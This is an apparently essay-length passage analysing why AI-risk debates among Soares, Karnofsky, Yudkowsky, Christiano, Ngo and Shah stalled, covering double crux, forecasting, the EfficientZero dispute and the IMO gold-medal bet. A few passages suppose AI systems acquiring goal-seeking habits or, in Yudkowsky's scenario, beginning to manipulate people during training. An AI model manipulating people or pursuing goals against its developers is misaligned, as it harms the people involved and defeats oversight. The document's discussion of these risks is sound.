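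Instead, the book got a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher make an argument like his own tool objection. By early 2015, after hearing reports from an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, he had concluded that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist.

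Karnofsky also listed several smaller influences. Progress in machine learning made him think agents might be easier to build than tools, and that it might be very hard to see how an AI system reaches its answers. A discussion with MIRI helped convince him its staff were not relying on tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes, and he was impressed by how critically Shulman read the literature. He thought his changing social circle was a relatively minor factor, although he shared a house with Beckstead, who is also on Soares's list.

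MIRI's arguments had been available to Karnofsky since 2007, and in his view Bostrom's book mostly repeated them. His view shifted because he had expected experts to have an answer to those arguments, then saw them fail to give one. He was responding partly to argument and partly to events, since the experts would have had nothing to react to if Bostrom had not made the case. This also fits Soares's explanation of why some disagreements last, because Karnofsky's main doubt was about what other people knew, which he could check fairly easily.

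This makes him a weak counterexample to Soares. He had been a public critic of MIRI and later came round, but he wasn't fully a settled expert. He had at first felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas, and had generally thought about them in his own time. Christiano had worked through the technical questions himself, so other experts' reactions to a book gave him much less reason to change his mind.

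Karnofsky also remained much less pessimistic than MIRI. After joining the AI company Anthropic, he told Robert Wiblin in a later interview that things had a roughly 50% chance of going well, even if people remain reckless.

### Whether more time or a better method would have helped

One reader of Soares's essay was surprised that he had spent so few hours, especially with Karnofsky and the others at Open Philanthropy, on critical disagreements about "the world's most important topic". Soares's colleague replied that the essay's list left out the many hours Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had put in. A thousand hours with one person would also take up a good part of a year, which Soares could spend looking for new approaches to alignment, recruiting people, or explaining the problem to the many researchers who already shared his technical intuitions. The colleague argued that after trying something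 a lot without much progress, you should at some point conclude that it isn't very tractable, at least for now. Agreement might come more easily once the field had matured and its arguments relied less on intuition.

High stakes don't settle whether to spend time on debate, because they make an hour of research more valuable too. How much influence the other person has matters more. By Karnofsky's own account, his change of mind was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI risk, so helping to change his mind was worth much more than persuading a typical researcher. The same would be true of the head of an AI company. Soares was mainly advising researchers on whether to argue with other researchers, and his advice applies less well to arguing with people who control a lot of money or computing power.

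Another reader asked how much of the time with Christiano had gone into double crux, a procedure taught by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning. *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) describes how two people who disagree about a claim, A, stop arguing about it and look for another claim, B, that they also disagree about and that would settle A for both of them. Each must accept that A is true if B is true, and false if B is false.

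In Sabien's example, A is the claim that middle school students should wear uniforms. B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. If both people agree that their disagreement about A depends on B, they can look for evidence about B. If B is too vague to investigate, they can repeat the process until they reach a claim they can research or test.

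A shared crux may be hard to find. A commenter on LessWrong supposed that each person has a crux in about a third of disagreements. If the two are independent, both people will have one in about a ninth of disagreements, and they will share the same one even less often, perhaps 5% of the time. Dan, who worked at CFAR, expected the method to be especially useful for disagreements such as whether to revive LessWrong or build a new site, and what a start-up should focus on. People in these disputes generally want the same thing and have a practical decision to make.

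*Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* identifies a problem more relevant to alignment research. If people disagree about how to judge what is true, each attempt to find a crux leads to another disagreement about how to evaluate it. Ngo and Yudkowsky had a similar problem when they kept returning to their different attitudes towards abstract theories.

Soares did not mention double crux among the methods he had tried, but he and Karnofsky did something very similar in late 2022. Soares had told Karnofsky that his draft essays on AI risk left out a key difficulty. They discussed it at length on Slack, then revised a written summary until both were reasonably happy with it. Karnofsky (2023) published the result as *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. One LessWrong reader thought it was possibly the best public example of a double crux, though they had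 not formally followed the procedure.

Soares thought training an AI to do really useful alignment research would very probably make it dangerous. As in the dialogues, he expected training to instil goal-seeking habits much more easily than good behaviour. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely. To pin down the disagreement, they imagined a deliberately simple training method, in which developers would take a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 and briefly train it to act exactly as a particular alignment researcher would.

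Karnofsky said that if this method had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, he would think people might simply get lucky with the first such systems. If the chance was 10% or less, he would think they needed some major advance. He suggested two possible cruxes: whether useful alignment research requires an AI to keep re-examining its own goals, and how much training an AI needs before it will reliably avoid terrible actions in unfamiliar situations.

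They had found the kind of questions that double crux is meant to find, but still disagreed about the answers. Soares was about 85% confident in his view, and said his confidence came from playing both sides of an imaginary game in which one player suggests a way the trained AI might go wrong and the other suggests something in its training that would have corrected the problem. Soares admitted that all the moves were made up and that it was hard to agree on who was being less plausible. He thought each of them expected to win.

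Karnofsky could imagine someone becoming perhaps 70% confident in Soares's view after thinking about it more. But he did not trust Soares to have thought about it as well as Soares believed he had. Karnofsky had also discussed related questions with Christiano and other machine learning researchers, and his low-confidence impression was that they understood Soares's intuition and rejected it.

He did come to understand this argument through the exchange, and found it much more reasonable than the one he had thought Soares's side was relying on. But he was still not sure that his overall estimate of the risk had changed at all. Soares says entrenched people can make small shifts like this. This is only one exchange, but it makes it harder to blame Soares's other failures on not having looked for cruxes carefully enough.

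The reader who asked about double crux also wondered whether either side could have backed down without losing face. The reader suggested breaks of several days, so that people could change their minds in private, and a kind of insurance in which the winner of a debate pays the loser. The 2021 dialogues offered little such protection, because other people could read along and MIRI published the logs. But Soares had lost hope about four years earlier, so the publicity of those dialogues can't explain why he did.

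Karnofsky's reversal shows that public critics can withdraw their criticism, and he published a long account of what he had got wrong. But he took about three years to change his mind, and much of what changed it happened away from MIRI. His circumstances were much closer to the private breaks the reader had in mind than to a live debate with an opponent waiting for an answer.

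## The view that the two sides reasoned by different standards

Soares and Karnofsky could not agree on whose moves in their imaginary game were less plausible, and they had no rule for deciding. Some participants in the 2021 dialogues had already noticed this kind of problem. They thought the two sides disagreed both about AI and about what counts as a good reason to believe something.

Soares raised the idea on 14 September 2021, while moderating the second session between Ngo and Yudkowsky. He suspected they had a "meta-crux", a deeper disagreement about which conclusions a given set of evidence can justify. This might explain why Yudkowsky was nearly certain of disaster and Ngo was not, even though they had much the same evidence.

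### How far to trust an abstract principle

Yudkowsky's case relied on consequentialism, the search for actions that lead to a chosen outcome. He considered this a looser version of expected utility theory, in which an agent scores each action by how likely its possible outcomes are and how much the agent wants them, then picks the action with the highest score. Ngo asked what successful predictions the theory had made.

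Yudkowsky first cited the Apollo programme as an example. Evolution had trained humans to run around the savannah, but they had also gone to the moon. When Ngo said he wanted predictions, Yudkowsky gave some very ordinary ones: people want some things more than others, and if a regulation stops someone from making money one way, they will look for another. Ngo thought these were too easy, because any theory can be made to fit what everyone already knows.

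Yudkowsky replied that evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex. He said no other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, even if a sceptic might call it common sense. Without evolution, organisms might just as well have wanted to roll down hills. Ngo agreed that the obvious facts were evidence for evolution, but pointed out that scientists have also used it to predict things they didn't already know, and that many people have misapplied it to psychology. He thought advance predictions were almost the only reliable way to tell good uses from bad ones.

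Yudkowsky said he would love to have such predictions, but that natural selection and humans are the only two major examples of general intelligence at work. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest without a map, who should try to work out which way is north and be less confident than someone with a map, but doesn't need to keep announcing that they lack one. He added that superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-range predictions, often manage without a clearly stated theory. Ngo replied that he thought people were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so weaknesses in the theory that they were lost mattered.

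Ngo and Yudkowsky continued the argument online, and the log of the talks between Shah and Yudkowsky reprints part of it. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was treating a mathematical tool as a theory about the physical world. In his analogy, people judging Newton's account of the planets should ask how he knows that the planets move as his equations describe, rather than ask him to prove first that calculus is powerful.

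Ngo accepted this for calculus, because it is clear how to apply calculus to moving objects. He was less sure that "consequentialism" was clear enough to predict anything. He said that when Yudkowsky told him something was a prediction of consequentialism, he was in much the same position as if the investor George Soros had told him it was a prediction of reflexivity, Soros's theory about how people's beliefs about markets change those markets. Ngo wanted new predictions to help him "distinguish crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors".

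Ngo's request was reasonable, because he couldn't inspect the idea in Yudkowsky's head and needed another way to check it. He could also point to Yudkowsky's earlier emphasis on self-improving AI as a precedent. Yudkowsky replied that his argument then had been correct but about the wrong subject. He compared this to a start-up worrying about how to serve a million users, then failing because it can't hire enough programmers to build its app.

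Ngo said that an argument like this needs the extra premise that nothing else will happen first and make it irrelevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and said people should learn to state such premises out loud. But they drew different lessons from it. Ngo thought Yudkowsky should be less confident that consequentialism would lead to extinction, since another surprise might come first. Yudkowsky also thought another surprise was quite possible, but said that expecting one that happens to save everyone is like expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matches your ticket.

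### One expected future or many

In MIRI's March 2022 question session, Matthew Gray, who posts as Vaniver, asked about another difference. When he read Yudkowsky, he felt he was getting parts of one coherent picture of the world. Other people often seemed to say things that were merely "not absurd", and he wasn't sure they expected those things to happen. He called the future that someone actually expects their "mainline", a word he picked up from Yudkowsky.

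Christiano answered that he did have a complete picture, but it was a broad spread of possible futures, so he usually answered questions with probabilities. He thought his picture covered many more questions than Yudkowsky's, since Yudkowsky sometimes declined to answer, saying the future is hard to predict. He also distrusted neat stories that fit everything, which he said usually work well only when someone makes them up afterwards.

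Shah was more puzzled. When he says something might happen, he means that it happens in a meaningful share of the futures he considers possible. He understood reasoning from a mainline to mean keeping one hypothesis and dropping the others, which seemed so obviously wrong to him that he suspected he had misunderstood. He was happy to have a mainline about whether rain would make the pavement wet, but didn't see why he should have one about something as uncertain as the future of AI.

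Soares thought the real complaint was about how people imagine the future. Nobody can imagine thousands of futures in full, so people break them into features and give each feature a probability. They can then lose track of which features are incompatible, like someone who claims to be imagining a number that is both even and odd. Pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd doesn't help, because they need to produce one number with both properties. Soares thought almost nobody did the equivalent for hopeful AI futures, and he asked Shah to describe one to Yudkowsky in detail.

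John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, described a similar use for a mainline. If you can find one detailed example that fits all your expectations, even an unlikely one, you know they are compatible. Shah agreed that this was very useful, though he wouldn't have called it a mainline. Gray then suggested that a mainline might just be the most probable of the futures someone is considering, even if its probability is below 50%. Shah said that by this definition, he had sometimes spoken from his mainline in the dialogues, and at other times from one of his ten or so most likely futures.

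So they were closer than the original question suggested. Shah didn't object to checking possible futures in detail, and Wentworth didn't claim that the one he checked would come true. They still differ over how much someone should say about futures they don't expect, and an exchange about Covid-19 shows why this caused so much trouble.

### A remark that sounded evasive and careful

When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how governments would react to AGI, Yudkowsky thought governments would probably do very little in advance, as with the mortgage crisis of 2007. If they did react, he expected them to react badly. He pointed out that early in the pandemic the US Food and Drug Administration had stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests.

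Ngo suggested another lesson, that governments "will be very willing to restrict the use of novel technologies" to avoid even a small risk of great harm, whatever the cost. Yudkowsky called this "absurdly, absurdly optimistic" and said he didn't know what to do when people talked like that. Soares warned that Ngo might not be reasoning the way Yudkowsky imagined. Ngo then said he had raised the lesson because Yudkowsky seemed to pick the pessimistic interpretation of each event, and that it wasn't what he most expected to happen.

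Some invented numbers show why the remark could be reasonable. Suppose someone considers three ways in which governments might respond to AGI:

| Response | Probability | Chance of a good outcome if it happens | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Some useful limits | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Strict limits | 20% | 70% | 14% |

The overall chance of a good outcome is 5 + 12 + 14 = 31%. Someone who considered only the most likely response would say 10%. Strict limits are improbable, but they account for nearly half of the total. Someone who weighs every possible response therefore has to mention strict limits, and is being careful when they add that they don't expect them.

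Someone checking whether each future makes sense would ask which governments would act in the last row, and whether they would restrict the dangerous systems. Yudkowsky made this kind of objection to Ngo, pointing out that the regulator had restricted tests that people needed and that governments had not agreed on a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. If the strict limits missed the dangerous AI systems, the chance of a good outcome in that row might be 10% instead of 70%. The row would then contribute 2%, and the total would fall to 19%.

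To this second person, "that isn't my mainline" sounds evasive, because it seems to excuse the speaker from checking a future that is raising their estimate. Gray reacted similarly when he read the log. He thought Yudkowsky was saying what he expected, while Ngo was being too optimistic to balance Yudkowsky's pessimism.

The check should also apply to pessimistic futures. Ngo asked what could have led people to forecast that many countries would impose such severe lockdowns, and Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't foreseen them. Yudkowsky still saw a basic difference between political history books and what people say when they imagine politics going well. In the question session, Ngo recalled arguing that history books written in Yudkowsky's style would also leave out "and then we survived the cold war".

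### Whether hopeful features fit together

Yudkowsky thought other people were more optimistic than he was because they described AI too abstractly to notice when their hopes conflicted. When asked how powerful their AI would be, they might briefly imagine it designing molecular factories and say it would be powerful enough to save the world. When asked how safe it would be, they might instead imagine it giving a mathematician a hint and say it would be very safe. They would then believe in an AI that was both powerful and safe without having imagined one.

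Shah thought this was a reasonable suspicion but didn't think it was true of him. He had the same complaint about stories of catastrophe. He could easily accept that a hostile superintelligence might wipe everyone out, but he found the stories vague about how people had built it and why it had turned out so badly. He thought simple concrete stories about the future were wrong and complicated ones didn't sound plausible, whether they ended well or badly.

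Both then gave concrete examples. Shah suggested that AI assistants could label the parts of a neural network in ordinary language, rewrite the network as readable computer code, or search for situations in which it would behave badly. Yudkowsky described a system that learns from video games, text, puzzles and robots. While its makers are debating whether to let it trade stocks, it begins manipulating people because it has worked out that some of its problems involve them. Shah could see how this might end in catastrophe if the programmers ignored the warning. Yudkowsky thought they might recognise the warning and still have no real fix, while AGI kept getting easier for others to build. The details helped them find where they disagreed but did not resolve the disagreement.

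Later in those talks, Yudkowsky said that, as a general rule, any consistent, reasonable account of how an AI works will be less hopeful than a forecast made by "freely combining surface desiderata", meaning things the forecaster would like to be true. Shah didn't understand why this should hold for every such account. Gray discussed this with Shah in March 2022, and they used simple arithmetic to work out when the rule holds.

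Gray thought hopeful plans often went wrong by treating incompatible properties as independent. Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so treating the two as independent implies that 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of numbers are both, when none are. Gray cited an analysis of cultured meat, in which larger tanks were better for some purposes and smaller tanks for others, while forecasts assumed the benefits of both.

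Shah answered that the mistake can also go the other way. Half of all numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by 4, so the same method gives 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5% for numbers that are both. The right answer is 25%, because every number divisible by 4 is even. In general, for two features A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the features tend to occur together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Ignoring it makes a combination of hopeful features look too likely only when the covariance is negative. Shah gave the example of OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. People had listed many abilities such a system would need, including long-range planning and teamwork, and thought it very unlikely that one method would produce them all. A fairly standard training method with a few additions was enough.

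Gray was thinking more about people who search for a solution and pick whichever one looks best. Shah agreed that searching can produce a bias. Suppose ten alignment schemes each have a 10% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But if they all depend on the same fact, and that fact has a 10% chance of being true, the chance is only 10%. Shah said he didn't make this mistake. Gray thought Yudkowsky would suspect nearly everyone of leaning towards optimism unless clear evidence showed otherwise.

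Shah has the stronger mathematical argument. Yudkowsky's rule holds only if hopeful features exclude each other or people are biased towards hope, and neither follows from people reasoning about features separately. The features that matter most here are an AI's safety and whether it is useful enough to end the danger. Yudkowsky thinks these conflict because the same abilities make an AI both useful and dangerous. That is a claim about AI that he and Shah already disagreed about, and calling their disagreement a difference in reasoning doesn't make it easier to settle.

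### Judgement that is hard to put into words

Yudkowsky had another explanation for why his arguments didn't persuade people. He said that to understand utility as he did, Ngo would have to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". One exercise might be to look at someone's inconsistent choices and work out how to take money from that person. For example, a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with and less money. Yudkowsky thought doing this a few dozen times might teach Ngo something that reading about it wouldn't.

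He believed that much of his knowledge came from experience using simple ideas that apply to many unexpected cases. Most of the people he argued with seemed to him to lack this experience. He had some hope of talking them out of particular mistakes, but said that "trying to convey the real source of the knowledge feels doomed".

If Yudkowsky is right that his opponents were missing something, the failure of the debates shows little about whether his view is correct, because the most important evidence never got into them. But Ngo pointed out in the question session that other people will seem to be missing something both when you know more than they do and when you are overconfident. Yudkowsky's impression of his opponents therefore can't show which was true of him.

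As a remedy, Ngo suggested that people "inhabit" Yudkowsky's view deeply enough to reach its conclusions for themselves. They would practise using his ideas on new questions, without having to accept them, and then try to explain in their own words why the conclusions follow. Yudkowsky wouldn't have to find the right words, and the new explanations might give both sides something clearer to argue about. Gray wanted to try something similar with Christiano's approach, and asked him to write down his standards for a good discussion.

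At the end of the session on 14 September, Ngo said that he hadn't changed his mind much but expected to move toward Yudkowsky's views after thinking about them for longer, though probably not most of the way. But the shift he reported in November came mostly from the arguments about coordination, and less from the deeper ideas about intelligence that the remedy is meant to help with.

One risk of this remedy is that people who spend months thinking in someone else's terms may come to believe the conclusions because the terms have become familiar. They therefore need to bring back an explanation that people who haven't done the same can check.

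### Misunderstanding as the simpler explanation

Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky had moderately different ways of thinking and very different ways of communicating. The logs contain plenty of evidence that communication was a problem. Yudkowsky had said that people should prepare for a "miracle", which Ngo took to mean an event with almost no chance of happening. Yudkowsky replied that such events are no use in plans. He put the chance of a miracle saving everyone at under 10%, largely because people were so unprepared to take advantage of one. Ngo then said he was much less confident about how far they disagreed, at least about how AI would think.

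Later that day, Soares suggested that the two men paraphrase each other. Yudkowsky said he would have trouble with this because he found Ngo's "epistemic helplessness" painful to type out. Ngo said he was also strongly against humble ignorance, though less so than Yudkowsky. They moved on without trying the exercise. The March 2022 discussion of these problems had problems of its own. Gray and Shah spent several long comments on a passing remark by Shah about perfect oversight of AI before Shah suggested dropping it.

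If misunderstanding were the main cause of the disagreement, estimates should move closer together once each side can state the other's view correctly. The few examples in the dialogues, such as Shah's corrected summary, don't show this. Misunderstandings wasted a lot of time, but they probably explain only a small part of the gap. A better test would be to have participants on both sides, including Yudkowsky, give probabilities before and after they all pass an ideological Turing test.

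It is harder to tell whether different standards caused the disagreement about AI or resulted from it. Yudkowsky complained that Ngo had asked him for advance predictions from his theory but hadn't asked for any from Christiano's essay on takeoff. If Ngo was stricter with conclusions he found less plausible, his standard didn't cause his doubts. Ngo also observed that the roles seemed to reverse when Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to forecast AI progress over the next decade, because Christiano was willing to be specific and Yudkowsky was not. Gray thought the cases differed, because Yudkowsky often said he had no special knowledge of the near future.

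Researchers could test this view by giving both sides arguments from fields such as economics or biology, hiding how each case turned out, and asking how far they trusted each argument. If Yudkowsky still relied on abstract principles much more than Ngo and Shah did, the two sides would have different standards in general. If all three gave similar answers, their disagreement would be mostly about AI. Ngo's observation about the reversed roles makes similar answers somewhat more likely, since it suggests that both Christiano and Yudkowsky are most specific about the questions they think they understand best.

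## The view that predictions and events settle what argument cannot

Christiano often tried to end an argument with Yudkowsky by asking for something to bet on. He thought that if they really expected different things from AI, they should be able to name events on which their forecasts differed, then wait and see who did better. This suggests another explanation for the deadlock. The debaters may have reasoned well enough but lacked observations that could distinguish between their views.

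An observation favours one view over another only if it was more probable under that view. The Bayes factor measures this by dividing the observation's probability under one view by its probability under the other. If two people each thought there was a 90% chance that language models would improve next year, the factor is 1, and the improvement gives neither of them a reason to shift toward the other's view.

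Few observations could help settle the takeoff dispute in 2021, because the two men disagreed mostly about the last few years before AI transforms the world, which nobody could observe yet.

### EfficientZero

In the autumn of 2021, a new system called EfficientZero reportedly learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. MuZero, a well-known DeepMind system, had trained on 200 million. Yudkowsky wrote that the EfficientZero result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to the AI of the day. He considered this line of research central to AGI, and DeepMind had put substantial effort into it.

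They first had to work out how big the jump was. The raw figures differ by a factor of 2,000, but they aren't directly comparable because MuZero had apparently reached higher scores with its extra training. Shah noted that the paper claimed scores 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best on the 100,000-frame test, which did not seem crazy to him. Yudkowsky thought ratios of scores meant very little. He wanted to know how many frames the previous best system would have needed to reach the same scores, and Christiano agreed that this was the natural unit. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that a more efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as many.

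Christiano and Yudkowsky then disagreed about whether a fourfold jump was surprising. Christiano guessed that the best methods had improved about fourfold one year and twofold the next, so another fourfold gain fitted the pattern. MuZero did not hold the record on this test when it came out. By late 2020, SPR, a system from a much smaller academic group, held the record. SPR was better at predicting what would happen in the game, MuZero used its predictions to search ahead for good moves, and EfficientZero combined these two strengths. Christiano thought an academic in the area would have expected this combination to do well, and would have said that MuZero's method was hard to reproduce. He conceded that the jump might be bigger than fourfold, which would make it "at least possibly surprising".

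His view rested on two generalisations. Giant jumps are rare when many people work on a problem and make slow, steady progress, and many people will work on a problem if it is worth a lot of money. Few people had tried to build systems that learn Atari games this quickly, and the skill had almost no economic value, so neither generalisation applied strongly. If DeepMind had made a serious attempt at the same test in 2020 and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of big progress, and EfficientZero would have counted against his view.

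Yudkowsky said Christiano's view had to "either defy or excuse" the jump. Christiano disagreed, because he thought jumps become less likely as more people work on a problem but never become impossible. He also argued that Yudkowsky couldn't support his own view much by citing isolated events to which Christiano had given a 10% chance. Yudkowsky would need to have given those events a higher chance without being worse at predicting the boring results that happen the other 90% of the time.

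To illustrate his point with invented numbers, suppose Christiano expects a jump in 10% of such cases and Yudkowsky expects one in 20% of them. A jump then favours Yudkowsky by a factor of 0.2/0.1 = 2. Each ordinary result favours Christiano by a factor of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so six of them cancel the jump (1.125⁶ ≈ 2.03). Anyone who counts only the striking results will give Yudkowsky too much credit.

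Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view depended on world-changing AI coming from mainstream research rather than a neglected area like this one. Christiano said that something like that was definitely essential to it. He expected anything close to transformative AI to attract far more work than language models did in 2021. A big application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. For example, he would be really surprised if the Atari paper turned out to be crucial to making robots work.

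This was progress, because Christiano had named something that could count heavily against him. But Yudkowsky pointed out that if an unprofitable test like Atari doesn't count against Christiano, then smooth progress on other unprofitable tests shouldn't count for him either. It is also hard to decide which fields are crowded. When the Wright brothers flew, few people were building heavier-than-air craft, but plenty were working on flight if that includes balloons. Someone who draws the boundary after the event can make almost any surprise fit their view. Christiano proposed making the predictions in advance.

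### Why they found so little to bet on

Christiano offered several times in the same conversation to bet on language-model benchmarks, computer vision, industrial robotics, translation, or which company would achieve something first. He expected to do better than Yudkowsky on practically any kind of question they could specify. Yudkowsky didn't know how to choose a question. Whenever he looked for a future event that Christiano would have strong opinions about, Christiano seemed to him to reply that the present world was too unlike the conditions he had in mind. Yudkowsky admitted that his own view had a similar problem, because he thought the future was mostly unpredictable, with rare exceptions.

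Christiano and Yudkowsky tried comparing forecasts for machine translation. Christiano's median forecast for 2024 was real-time translation about as good as a better-than-average bilingual person could produce while typing as fast as possible. Yudkowsky didn't offer a different forecast, and both doubted that anyone would make much money from it. Christiano then asked why the chance of an unexpected idea overtaking everyone's steady work would be roughly 50% for transformative AI but less than 10% for translation.

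Yudkowsky drew an analogy to human evolution, imagining an investor who wanted faster animals. For nearly all of history, this investor would have put money into better muscles and tendons for cheetahs, because human ancestors were slow and a little more intelligence did not make them faster, but eventually humans built cars. In the same way, general intelligence in AI might earn very little until there was a lot of it, so people who followed the profits would see no warning. Christiano replied that humans were useful to such an investor long before they built cars, because they are good at breeding animals. For him, the question was whether AI short of AGI would help people design robots, and Yudkowsky was claiming that it wouldn't help much.

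If Yudkowsky is right, his view's boldest forecast is about the end point, and it predicts little about the path. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes another of his arguments, that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know what to measure, without looking gradual at the time. A smooth graph drawn afterwards would then not refute him. This position is coherent, but near-term events can't provide much support for a view that makes few near-term forecasts, so anyone who holds it must base their confidence on something else.

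Yudkowsky suggested a few events he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. In the comments on Christiano's February 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he listed ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect to see many programmers paid that much, and he thought a $10 trillion model would come only after people had already faced the danger.

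Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 in which the economy grew by more than 10% a year in real terms. This is a lower bar than doubling, because four years at 10% add only 46%. But Yudkowsky could hardly win this bet before 2045 unless the world was visibly about to end, when money would be of little use to him. Christiano didn't expect any single result to be decisive, because he thought worldviews are usually "modestly undermined" rather than falsified.

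### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano did agree to forecast one event, which was whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO is an annual contest in which school students write full proofs for six problems over two days. In November 2021, Yudkowsky gave a probability of at least 16%, double the figure that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave at the time. Christiano first thought 2025 was totally out of reach, but settled on 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. He gave only 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth, in any contest from 2022 to 2025.

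Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money. Christiano proposed that if an AI won a gold medal, Yudkowsky should get one "bit" of credit, a Bayes factor of 2. He suspected Yudkowsky would want to claim more than that if it happened, so he asked Yudkowsky to state a higher probability in advance. After emailing him, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

The terms remained slightly unclear for years. Yudkowsky's forecast was about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, because he objected to an existing challenge's rule that the AI must be open source before the contest. Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. He explained how he would judge the bet in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market. The AI had to be built before 15 July 2025 and work within the contestants'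 limit of four and a half hours a day. It had to solve enough problems completely to reach the gold threshold without partial credit. It could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one, but Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

That July, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Both scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's, according to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result from a company that had not disclosed its methods in advance,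 pointing out that extra time or picking the best of several answers could greatly improve a contestant's score. Christiano accepted that he had lost. A commenter on his post reported that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

The forecasts of 16% and 8% give a Bayes factor of 0.16/0.08 = 2. An observer who is undecided about which man judges such questions better starts at odds of 1:1, moves to 2:1, and ends up 67% confident in Yudkowsky. Someone who starts at 10% moves from odds of 1:9 to 2:9, or 18%. If no AI had won gold, the factor would have been 0.84/0.92 ≈ 0.91, and confidence in Yudkowsky would have fallen only slightly.

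| Initial confidence in Yudkowsky | After the gold medals | If no AI had won gold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 90% | 95% | 89% |

To go from 10% to over 90%, an observer would need to see Yudkowsky win seven independent bets of this size in a row. Christiano also wrote that these updates are slow and that he would have liked more bets.

Even a factor of 2 may be too large an update. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, and neither had spent long on the question. One reader said he would update by a factor of only about 1.05, and Christiano agreed that a small update would be reasonable.

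Christiano had also written in 2022 that if AI won a gold medal, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. He promised a smaller change in the same direction if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He was therefore disputing Yudkowsky's confidence in a fast takeoff while giving it a 30% chance himself.

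Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also thought that in 2021 he had overestimated how hard a task in his own field would be. He didn't count this as a failure to forecast AI, because he had corrected much of the error within a week by looking at the problems, before seeing any new progress in AI.

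The bet was a poor test of the larger dispute, as Christiano had warned. He had never worked on automated theorem proving, and the field had attracted little investment and had no real trend to extrapolate. His claims about smooth progress concerned crowded, valuable fields. After the market resolved, one reader of his post admitted losing track of what had caused the disagreement.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals weren't much evidence about AI's mathematical ability either. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 Chen rated five of the six between 5 and 25, and the last at 50, a score he had given to only two other Olympiad problems since 2000. Google had already announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national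 contest, and its specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. So the 2025 contest had no problems at the levels where a new ability would have shown up. Epoch still thought the models had become more reliable, because they submitted one proof for each problem and the five proofs had no logical gaps.

The bet still counts despite Epoch's argument, which compares July 2025 with the months just before it. The two men made their forecasts in 2021, and most of the surprise had come before the medals for anyone following the field. But the argument does show how much luck can affect a single bet. If the exam had included two hard problems, as it does in most years, the same models might have missed gold, as Google's systems did in 2024 after solving four problems. Christiano would then have gained a little credit even though AI was just as good at mathematics.

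People also disagree about what a gold medal implies. In a comment on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, someone who appears to be Christiano wrote that Olympiad problems are much easier than research but not very far from it. The writer would be surprised if 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power, with a matching effort on data, were not enough to take AI from a gold medal to transforming research and development. Other commenters thought mathematics might be unusually easy for AI because computers can check proofs, so a system could become very good at it and remain incompetent at most other things. Both sides accept the medal, but they interpret it differently because they still disagree about how abilities fit together.

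### Hinton and Bengio

Events seem to have changed Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's views much more. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, both began warning publicly that AI could become an existential threat.

Hinton left Google that May. He told *The New York Times* he no longer believed that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or longer. In other interviews he explained that large language models have far fewer connections than a human brain but know far more than any one person, so he thought they might have a better way of learning. Many copies of a model can also share what each learns.

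Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other researchers once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within years or decades. He has also said that he knew about the arguments for years without taking them seriously enough, and that researchers find it hard to accept that their work might be harmful.

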